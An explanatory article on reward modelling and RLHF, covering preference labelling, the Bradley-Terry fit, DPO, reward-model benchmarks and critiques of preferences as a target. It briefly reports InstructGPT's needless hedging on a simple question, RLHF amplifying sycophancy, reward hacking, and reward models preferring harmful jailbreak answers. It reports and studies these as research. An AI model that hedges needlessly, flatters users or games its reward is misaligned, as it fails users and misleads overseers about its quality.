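# Reward modelling: turning human values into preference labels, and why it needs stable human judgment

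## What reward modelling is and what it asks of human judges

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system to do something that nobody can specify exactly. People called labellers compare answers and record which one they prefer, and each record is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the labellers' choices and expresses its prediction as a score. Developers then train the AI system to give answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

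In one such task, a labeller reads a Reddit post and chooses the better of two summaries, all printed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The post is by a twenty-year-old man who has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and asks what to bring and what to do. One summary mentions that the two met a few days ago but leaves out that he has never been on a date. The other mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves but leaves out that they have already met. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to somebody who reads only the summary, and they trained their labellers to judge the same way.

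Most people can answer that question in a few seconds, but nobody can write the answer down as a formula. The usual automatic measure for summaries, ROUGE, counts how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person, and critics had found that it tracks human judgment poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define "scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition will often satisfy it without doing what the person wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help if the robot's body is too unlike a human's for anyone to show it the movements, but people can still recognise a scrambled egg. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more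 easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

Reinforcement learning, which improves an AI system by trial and reward, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, far more than anyone can watch. Reward modelling therefore puts a model between the labeller and the system. The model imitates the labeller and can score every attempt. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

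### The pipeline and its history

The process usually starts with a language model that already writes passable answers because developers have trained it on examples that people wrote. This model, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Developers sample several answers to the same prompt from it, and sometimes from other models, and labellers choose between them or rank them. Developers then train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, so that the answers labellers chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The policy then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and use them to train the reward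 model and the policy again.

No person judges the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, 33,000 for which labellers had ranked the policy's answers, and 31,000 with no human labels, which were used for reinforcement learning. Only the reward model scored the policy's answers to those 31,000 prompts.

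The method was first used on simulated robots and Atari games rather than on language. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers kept the equal pairs in the data and left out the ones the contractors could not compare. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand, but about an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do one.

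Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries and collected 64,832 comparisons. When people compared summaries from their smaller model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, with ones written by Reddit users, they preferred the model's 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from written examples, the figure was 43%. In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so the team wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so even the people who set the standard disagreed on about a quarter of pairs.

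Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to requests from OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. That result did a lot to make RLHF standard practice.

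For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the last phase, they retrained their models roughly every week on fresh labels. They chose not to define either term and let the crowdworkers interpret them. Workers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time, well below the figure for summaries. The missing definitions are probably not the only reason, since open conversation is harder to judge than a 48-token summary. The pool of workers was also small, and at one point about 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

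### Labelling work in 2026

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media article based on leaked documents, that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review.

Miranda (2026) describes the routine in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*. The contractor reads a user's prompt, after a filter has tried to remove personal details, and writes a short summary of what the user seems to want. For each of four candidate answers, the contractor marks at least three passages, explains why they work or don't, and scores the answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly open to improvement). The guide lists too many emojis as a typical fault. Reviewers also mark down flattery and any hint that ChatGPT has a personal life. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts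 are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, "I found some information" is acceptable, but an opening such as "as a chef, I like to" is not. One reviewer described the work, which pays more than $50 an hour, as very rote and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Reviewers do not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, though Clubic, a French technology site, reports that they take extra care over medical, legal or financial answers that give no sources.

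This method records more than a choice between two summaries does. Four answers with four different scores give six comparisons, and the written reasons preserve some of why one answer beat another. The method also shifts much of the judgment from the reviewer to the guide. A reviewer who enjoys emojis is still supposed to mark them down, and if OpenAI changes that rule in March, a conscientious reviewer will score the same answer differently in April. The published accounts describe the rating work but not the training. The scores probably end up in a reward model, but that is an inference from how OpenAI built InstructGPT.

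Human labels are now one of several sources of reward. A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or run tests on its code, without a human labeller. AI feedback has also replaced human labels for some other tasks, beginning as early as 2022, when Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. That method kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to judge harmlessness, and the paper compared the result with a version that used human labels for both.

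The newest alternative is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to grade an answer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) both address "non-verifiable domains", meaning tasks where no program can check the answer. Developers used to need preference labels for these tasks, and rubrics have not necessarily made the labels redundant.

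At least some methods that use rubrics still depend on preference labels, though the labels are one step further from the final reward. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for generated images and other media, starts from pairs that already carry a preference label. It drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair and checks whether each leads to the same choice as the label. If the label is wrong, the check will favour a rubric that justifies the mistake. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a new rubric for each research question. The model's training reward combined human preferences, which were "the primary signal", with a format check and a language model's grade. With the preference reward alone, the rubrics picked the report that people had preferred in about 65% of test pairs, compared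 with 50% for guessing.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document saying that OpenAI's contractor projects can include more than ten thousand people. That figure covers many kinds of work and doesn't measure how much weight the ratings carry in training. Still, companies do not usually pay so many people for work they don't use.

### From a value to a behaviour

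A human value affects a model's behaviour in four steps. A person who holds the value judges particular answers, and each judgment becomes a label. Many labels together become a reward, which shapes the policy's behaviour.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a fault in InstructGPT that probably passed through every step of this chain. They valued honesty about uncertainty, so they instructed labellers to reward it. Labellers may therefore have tended to prefer cautious answers to confident ones. The comparison data recorded only the ranking, not that caution was the reason or that it suited this question and not others. A reward model fitted to such rankings will give hedging a higher score in general. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, such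 as the cannonball's size, weight and density. The researchers point out that the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspect that their instructions were part of the cause, but they did not test this. If they are right, a good value helped produce the fault, and nobody need have made a gross error.

Each conversion loses information. The interface that Bai and colleagues built let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, whether strong or moderate. A label can also differ from the worker's actual judgment. One contractor told Cox that they either pay no attention and choose at random or pick the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the training. Picking the worst answer reliably requires fairly good judgment, so a wrong label doesn't always mean the worker misjudged the answers.

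It also matters whose values the labels reflect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group of paid contractors, and they decline to call the result "human values". The contractors followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

### Stable, independent and informed

For a label to convey a person's value to the reward, the judgment behind it must be stable, independent and informed. A judgment is stable if the same person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again or asked an equivalent version of the question. It is independent if it does not itself come from the AI system in training or a similar one. It is informed if the labeller has access to the facts that decide which answer is better.

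Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

- **Not stable:** a labeller has all the facts and works alone, but settles close calls on a whim and would settle many of them the other way next week.
- **Not independent:** a labeller pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its pick, which may be consistent and well informed but is the chatbot's preference and not the labeller's (OpenAI's contractors lose their jobs for this, as Cox reports).
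- **Not informed:** a labeller chooses alone and consistently, but never clicks on the links, and so rewards an answer whose links are dead.

Bai and colleagues saw that last case in practice. They told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers, but the workers still often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. The researchers had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

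The agreement figures from these projects do not directly test any of the three demands. They measure how often two people give the same label, but they do not measure whether either person would give that label again. Two labellers can also agree because neither has checked the links, or because both have asked the same chatbot.

Meeting one of these demands does not always improve the others. A labeller who gets help from an AI system may well become more consistent and better informed but less independent. A stricter guide makes choices more repeatable but gives the labeller no new facts.

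Stability is the easiest of the three to mistake for quality, because a consistent labeller looks reliable. The worker who never opens a link will prefer the dead-link answer every time, so asking again will not expose the error. A trained reward model is completely consistent, giving the same text the same score every time, but that score can be wrong. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of not knowing. The other was fluent and detailed, but it gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The total is 538. The reward models scored the fluent answer far higher. The researchers had written that answer themselves, and they suggest that the models misjudged it because it was unlike the machine-written text in the training data, so this mistake may not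 be the labellers' fault.

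## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

A labeller makes a choice, and a reward model returns a number. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has an underlying reward, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both of its usual forms:

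P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward of answer A. The logistic function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), where exp is the exponential function, turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%.

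Nobody can observe these rewards, so developers have to estimate them. They let a neural network compute r and adjust it until the formula makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a single comparison, this means making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so it is 0.69 when the network gives both answers the same score. It falls to 0.13 when the network scores the chosen answer two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. Developers average the loss over all the comparisons and change the network's weights in small steps to lower that average.

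### From percentages to reward gaps

Suppose 100 labellers compare the two summaries of the young man's post about his first date, and 75 of them prefer summary A. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, because σ of that gap equals 0.75.

Training settles at a gap of 1.10 because the forces from the labels balance there. Each label pushes the gap in favour of the choice it records, with a force equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At that gap, the 75 labels for A each push it up with a force of 0.25, and the 25 labels for B each push it down with a force of 0.75, so both sides total 18.75.

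| Share of labels for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| 75% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| 90% | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| 100% | no finite value |

The last row applies to many datasets, because they hold only one label per pair and a single label is always unanimous. Training on one such pair alone would widen the gap between its two scores without limit. But the same weights score every answer, so similar pairs with opposite labels act much like a split vote on a single pair. Developers also stop training early, traditionally after one pass through the data. That may be overcautious. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models under many settings, and eight of their eighteen best had gone through the data twice.

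The gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters to them. If every labeller notices a misplaced comma but 40% miss a false claim, the comma can produce a larger gap than the false claim.

The labels also don't determine the absolute level of the scores. If A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.9, the model predicts the same choices as with scores of −10 and −11.1. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective. A score of 4 for a recipe and 2 for a poem therefore doesn't mean that the recipe is better, since no labeller compared them. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but this is only a convention.

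### The network

The usual reward model is a language model with a different last layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The backbone is the language model itself, which reads the prompt and the answer together and turns them into a long list of numbers. A linear head then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward. In training, the network processes the prompt once with the chosen answer and once with the rejected one, and the two rewards go into the loss. Developers usually adjust the backbone as well as the head.

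Much of a reward model's ability comes from the language model it is built on rather than from the preference labels. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models on the same sets of labels. The reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is good at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those built on models ten times its size.

### Rankings, ties and strength of preference

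The basic loss takes one winner and one loser, but labellers often record more than that.

The simplest way to use a ranking is to break it into pairs. A prompt with nine ranked answers then counts six times as much as a prompt with four, because it yields 36 pairs instead of 6, unless developers correct for this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this balancing as a separate topic.

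The alternative is to fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the remaining answers' rewards. If three answers have rewards of ln 3, ln 2 and 0, the exponentials are 3, 2 and 1, and the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

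The formula allows only two outcomes, so it has no way to represent a tie. Christiano and colleagues counted a label of "equal" as half a vote for each video clip, which pulls the gap between the clips' scores towards zero. Discarding ties is easier but loses the information that two answers are about equally good.

For strength of preference, Lambert lists a margin loss. The developer subtracts a margin m from the difference before applying σ:

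loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

A label of "much better" gets a larger m than "slightly better", so the network has to score the two answers further apart to reach the same loss. The drawback is that a score gap of 1.10 no longer corresponds to a three-to-one majority.

Refinements to the loss may matter less than the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several reward models descended from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The versions with modified losses all had lower average scores than the original. The researchers caution that this comparison covers only one family of models. For their own reward models, they kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on curating 26 million preference pairs. Language models and earlier reward models did most of the labelling and filtering.

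### Reward models that write a reason first

A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output layer. It reads the prompt and the answers, then writes an assessment ending in a verdict, which can be a choice between the answers or a grade for each. Developers can prompt an existing chatbot to do this, which makes it an LLM judge, or train a model so that its verdicts match preference labels.

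Writing an assessment first lets the model work through a calculation before giving a verdict. It also gives developers something to check, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. But it takes much more computation. An ordinary reward model reads an answer once and returns a number, while a generative one may write several hundred words about every answer, and reinforcement learning can require a very large number of verdicts. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a second run can also end in a different verdict. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, point out that this variation is noise from the writing process and doesn't represent the range of opinions among people. Each run still ends in one verdict, so developers still have to ask whose preference it represents.

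### Two uses of the score

The main use is to train the policy. Developers could simply look for the policy with the highest average reward, but a reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble those it has seen, and a policy free to go anywhere would soon leave that region. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is there to prevent this. The standard objective is to maximise the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

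r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. On average, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient β sets the price. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in most of their training runs. At that price, an answer that the policy has made twenty times more probable costs 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 points of reward. This equals the gap from a 54–46 split among labellers, so it is a fairly low price. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the answers varied and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one.

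The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Each of the starting model's probabilities is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

If 75% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the reward gap between the two is ln 3. If both answers were equally likely before training, a policy trained with β equal to 1 gives A three times as often as B, which matches the labellers' preferences. With β equal to 0.1, it gives A 3¹⁰ (59,049) times as often, so it almost never gives B, even though a quarter of labellers preferred it. Real training only approximates this ideal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual choice for RLHF)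 come close when they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Optimising the reward too hard causes other problems, known as overoptimisation.

The score can also be used without further training, in a method called best-of-N selection. The starting model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Shapira and colleagues work out exactly how this changes the probabilities. If an answer scores at least as high as a fraction U of the starting model's answers, its probability is multiplied by about N × U^(N − 1). When N is 16, the highest-scoring answers become about 16 times as likely, and an answer with a median score becomes about two thousand times less likely. Best-of-N is easy to set up, but the developer has to generate N answers for every prompt.

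Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward would not change which response it picks. In policy training, doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can train a policy on preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

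r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This looks useless at first, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It is an instance of the constant that preference labels could never determine anyway. Putting the difference into the ordinary loss gives

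loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)))

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute directly. Developers minimise this loss on the preference pairs, which makes chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training does not require sampling new answers or reinforcement learning. DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF in tests of sentiment control, post summarisation and short dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

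DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption about people, because its derivation depends on inserting the policy into the Bradley-Terry formula. If 75% of labels favour A, the target for DPO with β at 0.1 is the same shift of 59,049 to 1 as before. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO has no third outcome, so *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) had to extend the method to cover tied labels.

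A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, with β times the logarithm of the probability ratio as its score. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the first public benchmark for reward models, tested DPO models this way alongside ordinary reward models.

### Testing a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the chosen answer the higher score on labelled pairs set aside before training. Random guessing gets 50%. The maximum is usually well below 100% because people disagree. If labellers split 75 to 25 on every pair, even a reward model with score gaps that exactly match this split will agree with a new label only 75% of the time.

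Results on everyday preferences are modest. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best result rose to 0.84 when the researchers also supplied explicit measures of length, toxicity, refusal and relevance to the prompt.

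Benchmark designers try to avoid this ceiling by using pairs with a defensible right answer, such as working code against code with a bug. The first RewardBench served this purpose until scores bunched near the top, by which time its ranking had become a poor guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that gains from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently carry over to seven newer benchmarks. They also traced 16 of the top 20 models to the same base model or to very similar training data. Starling-RM-34B, which its developers fitted to whole rankings, comes first in the list of top models in the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench* announcement. Wang and colleagues report that it scores 45.5% on the benchmark's successor.

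The successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Ties, one of the six domains, instead uses requests with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

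These are some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | single score | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | LLM judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
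| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | single score | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters and uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss, comes first in the table, though Gemini is well ahead on mathematics, where working through the problem helps. The chatbots in the table date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares earlier reward models on RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks, and Skywork still does well, averaging 85.6% against 77.2% for RRM-32B, a generative model four times its size.

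RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge an answer without being misled by its style. In a comparison reprinted in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a version of the same model scores 96.0% overall and 93.5% on the hardest pairs. Older models in that comparison score between 42% and 63% on those pairs, so some fall below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Predicting what people actually choose is still harder. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 93.7% on the first RewardBench but 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among people, which no reward model could remove. A reward model can also score high accuracy when some of the labels are wrong.

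Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and the benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87. The scores were much less predictive for policy training. In 17 PPO runs, the lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they descended from a different language model than the policy did. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. The difference between the two uses may be partly because accuracy and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores a reward model gives to answers, while PPO also depends on their size.

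### What the fit assumes about labellers

The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a model of how a labeller chooses between two answers. Each answer has a true reward, which the labeller perceives with some random error, and the labeller picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

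In this model, the reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who the labeller is, when they judge, or how the instructions word the question. Suppose 60% of the labels favour A. This could mean that every labeller finds the choice close and leans slightly towards A, or that six in ten always choose A and the others always choose B. The fitted gap between the rewards for A and B is 0.41 either way. Split votes are common. Wang and colleagues found votes on both sides for 45.6% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair.

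An answer's reward must also stay the same whatever it is compared with. If 75% of labellers prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two reward gaps of 1.10 add up to 2.20, so the model must predict that 90% will prefer A to C. Researchers can check this prediction, and real labellers may not match it, for example if they judge A against B on accuracy and A against C on tone.

Some researchers have relaxed the assumption of a single fixed reward. Wang and colleagues' model produces a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, and Duan and colleagues treat the features behind the reward as uncertain. Both still use σ to turn a difference in rewards into a preference, and neither includes the labeller in the formula.

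Finally, the errors have to be independent, so that they cancel out as labels accumulate. Errors with a common source do not cancel. If reviewers follow a guide that wrongly penalizes a certain phrase, ten thousand labels will estimate the wrong reward more precisely than a hundred would. Personal habits cause the same problem when a handful of workers supply most of the comparisons, as happened at Anthropic. The loss still treats every label as independent, although each worker's habits affect thousands of them.

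## What is lost between a person's values and a choice between two answers

Suppose a labeller makes no errors. She knows the facts, reads both answers carefully and would choose the same way next week. Her label still records only which answer she chose and omits much of what she cares about.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints two answers to a user who asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline is not acceptable for training an animal, and the other lists some ways to do it. Suppose the labeller picks the first. She may have been thinking of the animal's welfare, or she may believe that hitting a dog makes it harder to train. The difference would matter if the next user asked about a painful method that works, but the label is the same either way. The label also doesn't show whether she found the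 other answer appalling or only slightly worse, or whether she hesitated because she thinks users deserve an answer to the question they asked. It doesn't show whose interests she counted either, although the user might have preferred the list and the pet would be worse off for it.

Losing track of which value decided a label has measurable effects. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model scored one safe and one harmful answer to each prompt.

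| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often more helpful, in a narrow sense, than a refusal. The combined model learned from both sets of labels without a record of which value each label expressed, and it scored the harmful answer higher than the refusal a quarter of the time. Developers can avoid this loss by recording which question the labeller was answering, but it is harder to record how she weighed several values within a single choice.

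### The argument against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. They call the usual approach "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises their account as three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

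One argument starts from the fact that a preference is, mathematically, just an ordering of two options. Concepts such as health, humour or helpfulness contain more information, because they describe a thing as well as praising it. To judge whether an answer is helpful, a person has to work out what the user is trying to achieve and whether the answer gets them closer to it. People build their preferences out of judgments like these, so a model that has only the preferences can't reliably predict what people would want in an unfamiliar case.

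Some values are also hard to measure on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equal. If the options were equal, a small bonus such as paid moving costs would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward model cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A labeller who has to choose will still pick one, and the label won't show that they had no preference.

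Preferences also change with time, context and the influence of other people, and some of those influences are harmful. For example, a person may have adapted their wishes to an oppressive or addictive environment. To decide which of that person's preferences to serve, an AI system then needs a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their role. A general-purpose chatbot should follow the norms of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows exactly what the user wants. If someone is thinking of emigrating, a good assistant helps them understand the options and leaves the decision to them. If a user wants to hurt somebody out of anger, it may try to dissuade them and may refuse to help. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its norms.

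Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labellers in RLHF don't usually report what they would like as users. They judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions. Developers could keep collecting these judgments and treat them as evidence of what a norm requires. The training would change more in how developers handle disagreement. Instead of counting labels as votes and siding with the majority, they might treat them as evidence about harm and give more weight to the people who would suffer it, since those people often know more about it.

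Under the proposal, somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does, and people who disagree about values will often disagree about that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they cannot give a definitive list of norms and that society will have to decide.

### The case for preferences as evidence

Preferences can be good evidence of people's values without being the same thing, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. They also accept using a single reward score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or correctness against length. Many requests to chatbots are of this kind. A reward model is also compact, whereas a full list of someone's preferences would be enormous and give no guidance on anything outside it.

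Information missing from one label can be recovered from many. If labellers keep choosing the honest answer, whether it is long or short, blunt or polite, the chosen answers have honesty in common, and a reward model can learn that pattern even though nobody wrote down a reason.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found evidence of this kind of learning. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark 19 features in Anthropic's comparison data, and estimated how much each feature changed a small reward model's score when the others stayed the same. Before the model was trained on those comparisons, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points. Afterwards it raised the score by 2.09, while the increase from eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had learned something about a value and become less sensitive to style, at least if GPT-4 Turbo recognises harmlessness correctly. In 26% of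 pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the answer that labellers had rejected.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise preference data but think it works when labellers understand the criterion in the same way, their views are stable, and the interface captures those views without distorting them. Tasks where one answer is clearly better probably meet these conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues expect more problems when labellers judge political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. Preference data is therefore hardest to defend for the questions on which people's values matter most.

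### One reward for people who want different things

Pooling labels from many people loses more information. Suppose that 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% gain nothing from A and 5 units from B. The average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for B. But if every labeller picks the answer that benefits them more, A gets 60% of the labels, and the fitted reward favours A by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

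Policy training makes this worse. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, users gain 1.3 on average. Every label was honest, but after ideal training on them with β at 0.1, the policy gives A about 58 times as often as B, and the average gain falls by more than half, to about 0.62.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college. The researchers call the student's income "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the labels but is not in the reward model's input. A labeller's identity and interpretation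 of the instructions are also hidden context.

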